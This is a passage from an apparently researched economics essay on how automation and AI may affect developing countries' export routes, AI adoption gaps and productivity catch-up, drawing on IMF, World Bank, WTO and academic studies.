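If owners in the North spend their AI rents on local teachers, cooks and therapists, wages there will rise above wages in the South, and the convergence that office AI produced could partly reverse. Imas says the picture for developing countries is "potentially more worrying" because many of them built their economies on producing commodities for rich countries. Handmade goods are a partial exception, because a weaver in Nepal can sell a carpet to a buyer in New York as long as the buyer trusts that no machine made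 it.

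## Is automation closing the export routes that made poor countries richer?

Since the 1960s, countries that grew rich have usually moved from farming to making simple factory goods for export, and then to more valuable goods and services. Low wages made the first step possible. If machines can do the same work more cheaply, countries that haven't yet taken that step may find it much harder.

### How exports made South Korea rich

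The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) uses South Korea as its main example of this route. In 1953 South Korea's GDP per person was $67, among the lowest in the world. The country exported textiles in the 1960s, then moved into heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. By 2020 its GDP per person had reached $33,000. That is a nearly 500-fold rise in current dollars, but American prices rose almost tenfold over the same period, so the real increase was closer to fiftyfold.

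Low wages let firms in poor countries export while they were still inefficient. AI Frontiers compares a garment worker who earns $3 a day with an American who earns $150. Even if the American sews ten times as many shirts, a batch that costs $3 in wages in the poor country costs $15 in the United States. The difference can cover shipping, delays and faulty goods.

Simple factories needed little equipment, so a firm could start small and reinvest its profits. Workers learned precision and supervisors learned quality control, and they took these skills with them when they changed jobs or started companies. But many countries with labour as cheap as South Korea's never built a large export industry. South Korea also had strong economic institutions and American support.

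### Fewer factory jobs, at lower incomes

The manufacturing route had narrowed long before today's AI. *Premature Deindustrialization*, by the economist Dani Rodrik, found that countries now run out of opportunities to industrialise sooner, and at much lower incomes, than the early industrialisers did. *Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper (Liu 2024), puts the peak share of workers in manufacturing at around 30% in high-income countries and around 20% in upper-middle-income ones. In poorer countries the share has stayed very low, and people who leave farming usually go straight into shops, restaurants and personal services.

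Rodrik attributes the change to both trade and labour-saving technology. Latin America lost the most, while Asian countries and exporters of manufactured goods largely avoided losses. Part of the apparent worldwide decline is therefore a shift of factories towards Asia, and the export route stayed open for countries that could compete. Viet Nam's recent growth suggests that the route is still open.

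Factory jobs can also decline without a similar fall in factory output. Rodrik found that rich countries lost many manufacturing jobs, but manufacturing's share of their output held up surprisingly well after adjusting for price changes. A lower peak in factory jobs may therefore mean that each factory needs fewer people, rather than that poor countries have fewer factories. That would still weaken the export route, because wages and skills spread through jobs.

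How much a country gains from its factories is also uncertain. In Liu's data for 1950 to 2010, manufacturing productivity grew by more than 4% a year in high-income countries but by only 0.7% in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Some of that gap probably comes from how the groups are defined, since countries whose manufacturing productivity grew quickly were more likely to leave the poorer groups.

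### Robots in rich countries, exports from poorer ones

Mexico is the best-studied case, because so many of its factories assemble American parts and send the finished goods back. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, compared local labour markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. Some had export plants in industries where American firms later installed many robots, and others did not. American industries might have bought robots because of Mexican competition, so Faber used robot adoption in other countries to isolate the effect of the technology.

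By 2015, average exposure to American robots had lowered a Mexican area's employment rate by 0.43 percentage points. Nationally, this came to about 270,000 lost jobs, or roughly 11,000 a year. Machine operators with little education lost the most. Exports and the number of export plants fell by similar proportions, which supports the idea that the robots were doing work Mexicans would otherwise have done.

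Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, used export records from each Mexican municipality for 2004–14 to estimate that one more robot per thousand American workers lowers growth in Mexican exports per worker by 6.7%. The actual increase in robots was about half that, so the implied loss over the decade is a little over 3%. They found no fall in total wage employment. Manufacturing employment fell in areas where the work was easy to automate but rose elsewhere.

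Both studies find lower exports, but only Faber finds fewer jobs overall. The studies cover different periods, which may explain part of the difference in jobs. By 2004, American factories had been installing robots for years, and Mexican firms may already have adapted.

Colombia had only 124 industrial robots in 2016, so researchers can study the effect of American robots there with little interference from local ones. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler and colleagues, 2021) uses social security records to track workers from 2011 to 2016. Employment and pay fell in the industries and areas most exposed to American robots, especially where firms had exported a lot to the United States. Women, older workers and employees of smaller firms lost more jobs than others.

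However, Kugler and colleagues found no statistically significant effect across whole local labour markets. The industries that lost jobs employ a small share of Colombians, and other firms may have gained from cheaper American inputs. The records cover only formal jobs, so they can't show how many people moved into worse-paid informal work.

Automation can also increase imports from poorer countries. *Robots, Tasks and Trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2018) studied trade between rich and developing countries over about two decades. A 10% rise in robots per worker in a rich country's industry was associated with a 6.1% rise in that industry's imports from developing countries, mainly because automated factories expanded and bought more parts. But exports to developing countries rose by 11.8%, so the rich country's net imports fell by 5.7%. In the paper's simulations, people in developing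 countries still tend to gain, because they can buy cheaper goods and sell more inputs.

Faber points out that the same researchers find no increase in imports when they look only at the United States. This may be why Mexico and Colombia fared worse than one would expect from the worldwide results.

Another explanation is that the effect depends on which industry automates. In *North-South Trade*, Baur, Flach and colleagues (2023) examined exports by individual firms in Brazil, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay from 2001 to 2007. Firms exported less when their own industry in the destination country installed robots, but more when industries that use their products did. A Peruvian textile firm might lose orders to an automated American textile mill but sell more fabric to an automated car factory. The results suggest that exporters gained on balance.

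These studies cover robots that mostly repeated a fixed set of movements. Poorer countries gained from them because people still had to do some steps of production, and firms could buy those steps more cheaply abroad. The gain would shrink if robots could do nearly every step.

### Has production moved back?

Automation can reduce a poor country's exports even if no factory leaves. A company may automate at home instead of opening its next plant abroad, so the poor country never gets the jobs that plant would have created.

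There is better evidence that robots slow new offshoring than that they bring existing production home. According to surveys reviewed in Artuc and colleagues' study of Mexico, about 4% of companies in several European countries moved some activities home between 2010 and 2012, and moves abroad remained much more common. The study also describes research by De Backer and colleagues, who found that companies in countries with more robots slowed their offshoring in 2010–14, but did not find that robots led multinationals to bring jobs home. In Spain, robots led some firms to start buying from low-income countries, according to research that Baur and colleagues cite.

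Individual cases are easy to misread. Faber describes two "Speedfactories" that Adidas built in Germany and the United States. They made 500,000 pairs of shoes a year with about 160 workers, compared with more than 1,000 in a typical factory abroad. In 2019, Adidas announced that it would close both and use some of the technology at suppliers in Asia.

Sometimes relocation causes automation rather than the reverse. Governments and companies want supply chains that are less vulnerable to disruption, and *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a 2026 press release from the International Federation of Robotics, predicts that new plants in high-wage countries will increase demand for robots. A poor country can lose orders because of tariffs or security worries even if the robots that replace its workers are more expensive.

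### When a robot undercuts an exporter

In Latham-Proença's example, a $50,000 robot is worth buying to replace a $65,000 worker in Seattle but not a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe. Low wages thus protect the Lilongwe worker from being replaced by a robot in the same factory, but they may not protect a worker who sews for export, because the customer can buy from another factory that uses robots.

Suppose the robot and the Seattle worker each make 10,000 shirts a year, and the Lilongwe worker makes a third as many. Labour costs $6.50 a shirt in Seattle and $0.60 in Lilongwe, while the robot costs $5 a shirt. If shipping adds $0.50, a shirt from Lilongwe reaches Seattle for $1.10, ignoring materials and other costs, so the exporter still undercuts the robot. The table shows how that changes if the annual cost of a robot halves every three years.

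| Annual cost of a robot in Seattle | Robot cost per shirt | What becomes profitable | Years from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5.00 | Replacing workers in Seattle | 0 |
| $11,000 | $1.10 | Replacing imports from Lilongwe | 6.5 |
| $6,000 | $0.60 | Replacing workers in Lilongwe, if robots cost the same there | 9 |
| $3,000 | $0.30 | Replacing workers in Lilongwe, if robots cost twice as much there | 12 |

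For two and a half to five and a half years, the factory in Lilongwe can no longer compete in Seattle but has no reason to buy robots. It could keep its customers by paying its workers less. When a robot costs $8,000 a year, its work costs $0.80 a shirt, so the exporter would have to halve wages to cut its labour cost from $0.60 to $0.30 a shirt. Workers would experience the fall in export prices in Korinek and Stiglitz's clothing example as this kind of pay cut.

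Buying robots later wouldn't win the Seattle customers back. Faber argues that if robots cost the same everywhere and can do the work without help, firms should always put them near their customers to save transport costs. Installation also costs another 40% to 150% of a robot's purchase price, and the specialists who do it are easier to find in the United States than in Mexico. Cheap electricity or low taxes could still attract automated factories to a poor country, but low wages no longer would.

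Suppose an automated factory in China competes with workers in Bangladesh for European customers. Both have to pay for shipping. If robots and shipping cost the same in both countries, the Chinese factory can undercut Bangladesh only when robots are cheap enough for Bangladesh to use them too. To have an advantage, China would need cheaper machines, cheaper credit, more reliable power or more technicians.

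China's experience suggests that robots help an exporter take sales from others. Lin and Li (2025) find that robots substantially increased China's exports between 2009 and 2019, most clearly in resource-based, low-tech and medium-tech goods, which include many of the products poorer countries start by exporting. Other developing countries can use robots the same way. In a study of 60 economies between 2005 and 2020, Nurillaev finds that a country's own robots improve its export competitiveness, more so in developing economies than in advanced ones.

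### Factory robots and humanoids in late 2026

About five million industrial robots were working in factories at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed about 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The table uses figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR).

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Share of world | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
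| China | 354,000 | 59% | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | 6% | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | 6% | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 5% | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | 4% | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | 2% | +15% |
| Mexico | under 5,200 | 1% | −7% |
| Brazil | 4,300 | 1% | +38% |

The usual description of rich countries automating while developing countries supply cheap labour is therefore no longer accurate. Popa (2026) reports in *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* that robot installations in the European Union fell by 11%. But robots are not spreading throughout the developing world. India, Mexico and Brazil together installed about 20,000, just over 3% of the total. Brazil's increase probably came from Chinese carmakers building plants there, which would raise Brazil's GDP by more than its GNI.

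Humanoid robots could eventually do work that fixed machines can't, but they are still rare in production. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reported that research institutions bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025, and that some companies used theirs to collect AI training data. Carmakers were testing at most a few dozen per plant.

Sales of humanoid robots are growing very quickly. The market research firm IDC put worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). A Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 from China alone, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). The counts differ widely, and neither measures how much useful work the robots do, though the Chinese group describes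 humanoids as already in routine use. Reuters reports that Bank of America forecasts 90,000 shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030.

### Can Bangladesh and Ethiopia still rely on clothing?

Clothing has been slower to automate than cars or electronics, partly because cloth bends and slips. In 2025 three groups of industries (electronics, cars, and metal and machinery) took 72% of China's new robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). But robot installations in China's textile industry grew by 29% in 2024, from a small base, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. This growth doesn't necessarily mean that sewing is being automated, because textile robots may only weave or move fabric.

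AI Frontiers cites a prediction that Bangladesh could lose as much as 60% of its garment jobs in 15 years, or about 6% of the remaining jobs each year if the decline were steady. Mexico's experience with American robots gives little support for losses on this scale. But it doesn't rule them out, because American robots competed with only some Mexican workers, while sewing robots that worked well would threaten the garment industry's main task.

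Bangladesh has garment factories, experienced managers and foreign customers, so it could automate gradually and keep some of its exports while losing jobs. Ethiopia, which entered the industry much later, has fewer garment jobs to lose but could miss the growth it hoped for. AI Frontiers argues that competitive garment factories are beginning to need AI-controlled cutting machines and inventory systems. If a new factory has to buy expensive equipment before it can win its first order, low wages are no longer enough to enter the industry.

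How much this matters may depend on timing. In *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, the IFR expects AI to become common in traditional industrial robots over the next five to ten years. A country could still have time to build an export industry, but less than the roughly two decades South Korea took to move from textiles to electronics.

### Selling office work from a distance

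Some countries hoped to skip factories and export office work. India and the Philippines built large industries this way. Kenya wants to create a million outsourcing jobs in call centres, data labelling and similar work within five years. Remote workers for foreign companies can earn two to four times as much as factory workers, according to AI Frontiers.

*The Algorithm Divide*, a 2026 opinion article from the United Nations University, argues that AI is taking over these services before most developing countries can enter the market, but it gives no data on jobs or exports. AI Frontiers cites an expectation from late 2025 that outsourcing in India will lose perhaps half a million jobs within three years.

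Low wages give less protection here than in factories, because software has no shipping costs and needs no local technicians. Suppose a call-centre worker handles 10,000 calls a year and costs $50,000 in the United States or $8,000 in the Philippines, which is $5 or $0.80 per call. Once AI undercuts the American worker, it has to become about six times cheaper to undercut the Filipino worker. Robots whose cost halves every three years would take eight years to become that much cheaper. AI would take about one year if its price for a given level of performance keeps falling by a factor of five to ten a year.

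Even then, AI may handle only some of the calls. If it handles 60% of them at $0.20 each, the Philippines keeps $3,200 of every $8,000 in export revenue. An outsourcing company that ran the AI itself could collect another $1,200, but would have to pay some of that to the AI's owner. To keep all the workers employed with AI still handling 60% of calls, the total number of calls would have to rise to two and a half times its current level.

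AI could instead help these workers. If it let each Filipino worker handle 25% more calls, the cost would fall to $0.64 a call. The company would need 20% fewer people for the same number of calls, but it could compete for the many calls still handled in rich countries at $5 each. Liu notes that because AI tends to help weaker workers most, developing countries might also take over more skilled work from expensive employees elsewhere.

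A drop in outsourcing jobs would not by itself prove that AI was responsible, since foreign clients also cut their budgets during a downturn. A downturn should reduce many kinds of work at once and lower revenue along with employment. If AI is replacing people, jobs should disappear first in tasks it does well, such as data entry, and revenue per worker should rise. The jobs should also be harder to win back when clients start spending again.

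Liu calls the longer-term danger "premature de-professionalization". In the paper's simulations, the share of people working in finance, software and professional services eventually levels off or falls, as manufacturing's share did, because AI raises these workers' productivity faster than demand for their services grows. In developing countries the peak comes earlier and at a lower income, and late adopters of AI can end up exporting mainly commodities.

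The growth benefits in the same simulations are small if AI helps only these services. Even when it raises their productivity growth by half, real income is 2.4% higher after 100 years. If AI improves productivity throughout the economy, the gain is 19%. However, the model has no capital, so it leaves out the investment that could speed up growth and the profits that AI's owners would collect.

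## Do poorer countries use AI less, and gain less when they use it?

Developing countries could make up for lost exports by using AI in their own clinics, farms and offices. For that to happen, people need electricity, a device and an internet connection. They also have to use AI for a substantial part of their work, and that use has to raise output. Most statistics count a shopkeeper who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month as a user, even though this use adds nothing to GDP.

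The gap between richer and poorer countries is wider for intensive use than for access. The first four rows of the table compare the Global North with the Global South, and the last two compare high-income with middle-income countries.

| Measure | Richer countries | Poorer countries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to electricity | 98% | 89% | 1.1 |
| Internet use | 90% | 66% | 1.4 |
| Basic digital skills | 70% | 48% | 1.5 |
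| Used generative AI in early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.8 |
| ChatGPT visits per internet user, May 2025 | – | – | 3 to 8 |
| Value of the time AI saves, as a share of GDP | 4.2% | 0.6% | 7 |

The first four rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the fifth from the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and the last from Fan and Nguyen's IMF working paper, *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026). Low-income countries are much further behind. Internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. AI saves time worth only about 0.1% of GDP in low-income countries. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude use relative to population is about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India and 23 times as high as in Nigeria.

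### Who is online, and who uses AI

Internet access explains much of the difference in how many people use AI. About 31% of internet users in the North use it, compared with 23% in the South. If the South's internet users adopted AI at the North's rate, about 20% of its people would use it instead of 15.4%. The gap between North and South would shrink from 12 percentage points to more than seven, with the rest remaining because fewer people in the South are online. This calculation is rough, partly because Microsoft uses internet access to estimate AI use.

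In sub-Saharan Africa, about 60% of people live within range of mobile broadband but don't use it, and another 13% live out of range. For the poorest fifth of the region's population, the cheapest device that can go online costs about a month's income. Some 600 million people in the region have no electricity. *Unlocking the Potential*, an IMF study of the region (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), identifies shortages of technical skills and weak institutions as further obstacles. A lack of local data centres matters less for access, because people can use models that run abroad.

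Some countries depart from the pattern. The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking at 70%, while the United States, where companies build many of the best models, was only 21st at 31%. South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter (Davison, 2026, *SA's AI future is leaving millions behind*), more than any other African country Microsoft measured and slightly more than Japan. Thailand, an upper-middle-income country like South Africa, was at only 12.4%, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

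Language probably explains part of that difference, since English is an official language in South Africa. Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report* found that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where models have little local-language text to learn from. This obstacle can shrink quickly. In South Korea, use rose by about five percentage points in half a year after OpenAI released a model with much better Korean. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the number of users grew by 36% in Thailand, 31% in Laos and 25% in Viet Nam, compared with about 20% in the Global North.

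Microsoft's figures are least reliable for the countries that matter most here. The company starts with records from Windows computers, then adjusts for how many people own a computer and how many use phones instead (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). Where most people go online by phone, the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment. The data also cover Apple devices only partly and are incomplete for Russia, Iran and China (The Star, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, 2026). In an earlier edition, Microsoft put use in China at 15.4% (Campus Technology, *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*, 2026). That is close to the average for the Global South, which is hard to believe for one of the two leading AI powers.

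### Is the gap closing?

The gap between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio of their adoption rates has hardly changed. The second-quarter figures come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
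| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

We would expect a steady ratio if the South were following the North along the early part of an S-curve, some years behind. The number of users in the South grew by about 24% over the year. At that pace, the South would reach the North's present level in just under three years, or in about four if it instead kept adding three percentage points a year. Both delays are much shorter than the ten years in Latham-Proença's central scenario. However, his model concerns machines that take over production, whereas Microsoft counts anyone who used a chatbot during the period.

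### How much work does AI do?

To measure intensive use more directly, Fan and Nguyen examined samples of one million conversations with Claude, taken between January 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's software matches each conversation to a task in a particular occupation, and Claude estimates how long the task would take with and without AI. By these estimates, modifying software saves about 3.2 hours per conversation and answering a customer's question saves about 0.3. Fan and Nguyen scaled the conversations up to all AI platforms and valued each hour saved at the local wage for that occupation.

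The total came to $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP in the 86 countries with suitable data. Other assumptions about the size of the AI market give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. High-income countries account for 96% of the $2.7 trillion. Low wages alone can't explain the gap, because it is also large relative to each country's GDP.

In poorer countries, AI also helps a narrower group of workers. Fan and Nguyen measure this with an index that is zero when AI's time savings are spread across high- and low-paid occupations in proportion to employment, and approaches one when nearly all the savings go to a small, well-paid group. The index is 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals are fewer than 5% of workers. The index is falling in a growing number of countries, including many middle-income ones, as people use AI for more kinds of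 work. AI use is broadening faster in countries where English is an official language.

The data probably exaggerate both gaps. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds tasks that appear only a few times in a country, so countries with few users lose more of their conversations and appear to use AI for fewer tasks. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three periods, every remaining conversation belonged to a single occupational group. The scaling also assumes that other AI platforms have the same mix of countries as Claude. If people in poorer countries rely more on free or Chinese chatbots, their estimated share of time savings is too low. But the data also leave out companies that build Claude into their own software, and these companies are probably more common in rich countries.

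Fan and Nguyen assume that AI saves as many hours on a given task in Uganda as in the United States, so their time savings also can't show whether a poorer country gains less from the same use. One reason to doubt this assumption is that AI tools can perform worse far from where their developers trained them. The developers of one dermatology app reported about 70% accuracy on mostly light-skinned patients. When researchers tested the app on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the correct diagnosis only 17% of the time.

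Poorer countries also have less of the work that today's AI does best. About 57% of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture, compared with 3% in high-income countries. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, gives the small role of knowledge-intensive services in poorer countries as a main reason they may benefit less.

AI has had little visible effect on national output figures so far. The IMF estimates that effective adoption could eventually add up to half a percentage point a year to world growth. But IMF official Era Dabla-Norris said the gains visible in aggregate productivity data are much smaller so far, according to now財經's *IMF和OECD警告貧窮國家無法受惠AI發展*. The best available evidence on whether poorer countries will turn AI into output is therefore their record with earlier technologies.

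### Why productivity is slow to catch up

In the IMF working paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) studied how often countries moved closer to American productivity between 1960 and 2015. They sorted countries into four groups by total factor productivity (TFP) relative to the United States, with boundaries fixed at the 1975 quartiles. A country leaves the lowest group only if its TFP exceeds 65% of the American level, so a poor country whose TFP grows at the same rate as America's stays in the same group.

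Imam and Temple then counted moves between groups over five-year periods. This is a Markov method, in which the chance of moving depends only on the group a country is in now, not on how it got there. Of 1,097 five-year transitions, 449 began in the lowest group, and about 51 of those ended in a higher one. The chance of leaving is therefore 11.4% every five years. If that chance never changes,

mean exit time = 5 years / chance of leaving = 5 / 0.114 = 44 years.

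They repeated the calculation for the ratio of capital stock to output and for a human capital index based mainly on schooling. They used the same transitions and drew the boundaries in the same way.

| Measure, relative to the United States | Chance of leaving the lowest group in five years | Mean exit time |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 31.0% | 16 years |
| Human capital | 15.9% | 32 years |
| TFP | 11.4% | 44 years |

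So countries have found it easier to accumulate machines and schooling than to become more productive with them. Countries in the second-lowest TFP group were also slightly more likely to fall back over the next five years than to move up.

The exact times depend on how countries are grouped. When Imam and Temple lowered the first boundary from 65% to 20% of the American level, the mean exit time for TFP fell from 44 years to eight. Measuring moves over ten years instead of five reduced it from 44 years to 30. They still found slow movement towards the frontier in most of their other checks, but 44 years is not a prediction for any particular country.

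The spread of the internet and mobile phones did not obviously speed up exits. The mean exit time was 38 years before 1995 and 56 years afterwards, although the difference could be due to chance. This is compatible with the stronger average catch-up after 1990, because countries in the middle can gain ground while those at the bottom do not.

Countries with more human capital left the lowest group much sooner. The mean exit time was 28 years for countries above the median in human capital and 79 years for those below it. Differences in workforce skills explain only a modest part of today's productivity gaps, so Imam and Temple suggest that human capital matters more for how quickly a country can absorb new techniques.

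However, human capital may not be the cause. Countries with more schooling also tend to have better managers, banks and governments, and many of them start closer to the boundary. Once Imam and Temple account for a country's exact starting productivity and income, human capital no longer predicts whether it will leave the lowest group, but it still predicts how fast productivity grows. After similar adjustments, a country whose human capital is higher by 20% of the American level gains on American TFP by about 0.8 percentage points more a year.

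### Idle tractors and useful phones

Imam and Temple use early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa to illustrate the difference between having a technology and benefiting from it. Manufacturers had designed the machines for places with different wages and farms. Many tractors stood idle or lost money because farmers lacked credit, fuel and repair shops. A country could import a tractor in weeks, but building the businesses needed to keep it running took much longer.

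The same problem can limit the gains from AI. Suppose a hospital can treat 60 cancer patients a year, and an AI system raises the number it diagnoses from 100 to 200. The hospital can still treat only 60 until it gets more drugs and staff. Doctors might make better choices about which patients to treat first, but the extra diagnoses do little for those who go untreated.

By contrast, mobile phones spread rapidly and paid off in the fishing industry of Kerala, in southern India, because the fishermen lacked only information and could act on it at once. They already had boats and buyers, but at sea they couldn't tell which market would pay most for their catch. With a phone, they could compare prices before deciding where to land.

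Many uses of AI will fall between the two. During the Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds spread through Asia, farmers at first didn't know when and how to use them. They learned from their own harvests and their neighbours', so a technology that disappointed early adopters could still prove worthwhile later. AI might speed up this learning by answering farmers' questions, but it can't supply fertiliser or credit.

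### What different kinds of AI would do to catch-up

Imam and Temple distinguish three effects that AI could have at the same time. It could raise productivity at the frontier, make skilled workers more productive, and make existing techniques easier to learn and adapt. The first effect would leave poorer countries further behind unless they kept pace.

A rise in the relative pay of skilled workers tends to favour countries that already have many of them. Imam and Temple calculate that if skilled workers' pay rose from 1.8 to 3 times that of unskilled workers, the effective workforce of countries with high human capital would grow by about 10% relative to that of countries with low human capital. The shift is only about half as large if countries with low human capital keep improving their education. These effects are small compared with the income gaps between countries, and the calculation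 does not include any change in how quickly countries adopt new techniques.

Only the third effect directly helps countries leave the lowest group. Imam and Temple project what would happen if AI made upward moves more likely, either everywhere or mainly in countries already well placed to use it.

| Scenario | Mean time to leave the lowest TFP group | Share of countries in the lowest group after 25 years | After 100 years |
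|---|---|---|---|
| Countries keep moving at the historical rate | 44 years | 51% | 48% |
| AI helps countries everywhere | 29 years | 40% | 34% |
| AI helps mainly well-prepared countries | 59 years | 56% | 55% |
| All countries move like those with high human capital | 29 years | 36% | 26% |

Even when AI helps countries everywhere, a third are still in the lowest group after a century, and only about 11% are in the highest, compared with 9% at the historical rate. The third row is more pessimistic than its description suggests, because countries leave the lowest group more slowly than they did before AI.

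The projections show what would follow from assumed changes in mobility and use no data on AI. In the second row, Imam and Temple in effect assume that AI raises the chance of leaving the lowest group in any five-year period from 11.4% to about 17.5%. They don't estimate whether AI can do that or forecast how fast it will spread. They also give Malawi and India equal weight and leave out trade, job losses and AI rents, so the results can't be converted into shares of world output.

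The historical rates come from a period when people had to adapt new technology themselves. Engineers chose the equipment, managers reorganised the work, and mechanics fixed what broke. AI that could do much of this would weaken the link between a country's schooling and its progress. Imam and Temple acknowledge that the historical relationship may not hold in an economy that relies heavily on AI. The AI would still need reliable power and someone willing to finance the machines.

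## What do quantitative forecasts of AI's effect on countries' incomes show?

The main published forecasts predict that AI will raise incomes in every group of countries, and most predict the largest gains in rich ones. The predicted effect on developing countries' share of world GDP is small, usually less than one percentage point over ten to fifteen years. These forecasts assume that AI makes workers more productive without replacing them throughout the economy.

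### The IMF's global model

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, divide the world into eight groups of countries and estimate how much AI raises total factor productivity (TFP) in each. They use three inputs. Exposure is the share of workers in occupations whose tasks overlap most with AI's abilities. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals one if a country can freely obtain AI technology and data, and is lower if it can't. A country's productivity gain is then

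gain = American gain × (preparedness × exposure) / (American preparedness × American exposure) × access.

Low-income countries have about 45% of American preparedness and, weighting sectors by their share of GDP, about 60% of American exposure. Because these inputs multiply, low-income countries' productivity gain with full access is only a little over a quarter of the American one.

Economists disagree about the size of the American gain. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American TFP by 0.7% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 6.8%. They use the same method, multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the cost it saves on each. Acemoglu assumes that firms will profitably automate 4.6% of tasks and save 27% of the labour cost, while Aghion and Bunel assume 30% of tasks and savings of 40%. Cerutti and colleagues use two TFP gains between these estimates,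 1.5% and 4.3%.

They then put these gains into a model in which countries trade, save and invest. In the high case, US GDP after ten years is 5.4% higher than it would be without AI. The gain is 4.4% in the EU and Switzerland, 4.7% in other advanced economies, 3.5% in China, 3.0% to 3.2% in other emerging markets, and 2.7% in a low-income group that includes Nigeria and Bangladesh. A residual group of mostly low-income countries gains 2.2%. In the low case, every gain is about a third as large.

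Cerutti and colleagues conclude that advanced economies could gain more than twice as much from AI as low-income countries. This fits the United States better than Europe, which gains about 1.6 times as much as the low-income group. The gap in GDP gains is smaller than the gap in productivity gains, probably because poorer countries benefit from cheaper imports and stronger demand for their exports.

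In the high case, applying each group's gain to its current output lowers developing countries' share of world GDP from 39.4% to 39.0%, or from 22.6% to 22.3% without China. The developing-country groups include a few high-income countries, such as Chile and Russia, so the 39.4% starting share is higher than the World Bank's 35%. At 2025 growth rates, developing economies would make up the loss in about eight months.

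Catch-up also slows only slightly. The low-income group loses about a quarter of a percentage point a year relative to the United States, and no group becomes poorer. If export restrictions halved the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging markets other than China, their GDP gains would fall by about one percentage point. The share of world GDP held by developing countries other than China would then end near 22.1%. Raising each country's preparedness to the level of the best in its group would narrow the gap but not close it.

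The model has no foreign ownership of firms, so it leaves out AI rents that flow to shareholders abroad. Because of these flows, a country's share of world GNI could fall by more than its share of world GDP.

### Why the dollar falls in the model

A country's real exchange rate compares its prices with other countries' prices, converted to the same currency. When a country's exporters become more productive, they can pay higher wages, and barbershops and clinics have to match those wages. This makes services more expensive, which raises the real exchange rate. Economists call this the Balassa–Samuelson effect.

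Cerutti and colleagues find the reverse for AI, because the United States gains more than other countries in services that it doesn't export, such as education and health care. Suppose an American export firm pays $50 an hour, and a clinic visit takes an hour of work and costs $50. If AI halves the time a visit takes, the price falls to $25. The clinic's staff can now provide twice as many visits, which raises GDP at constant prices. At market exchange rates, however, the clinic's output is worth the same as before, because each visit sells for half as much.

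In the model, the dollar depreciates modestly in real terms, most of all against the currencies of emerging and low-income countries. This offsets some of these countries' loss of share in world GDP at market exchange rates. In the high case, the loss would disappear if their currencies rose about 1.7% in real terms against those of advanced economies. The loss would remain when measured at purchasing power parity, which values a clinic visit equally everywhere.

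The cheaper dollar also helps American exporters. AI raises investment in advanced economies, but their exports rise enough that they borrow less from abroad. In Alonso and colleagues' robot model, by contrast, higher investment in the rich region draws capital out of the poor one. The difference depends partly on which work AI improves. If robots made factories in rich countries much more productive, the usual Balassa–Samuelson effect could return, and developing countries' share of world output would fall more at market exchange rates than in physical terms.

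### Forecasts that focus on trade

The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* projects larger gains over a longer period. In its simulations, AI lowers the cost of trading, takes over some tasks from workers and becomes a traded service itself. By 2040, these changes raise world GDP by 12% to 13% and trade by 34% to 37%.

If poorer countries don't catch up in digital technology, incomes would rise by 14% in high-income countries and 8% in low-income ones. Middle-income countries would gain 11%, according to the summary republished by WITA, a trade association in Washington. If all developing countries gained 11%, their share of world GDP would fall from 35% to 34.4%. Low-income countries' share would fall proportionally more, but they produce very little of world GDP.

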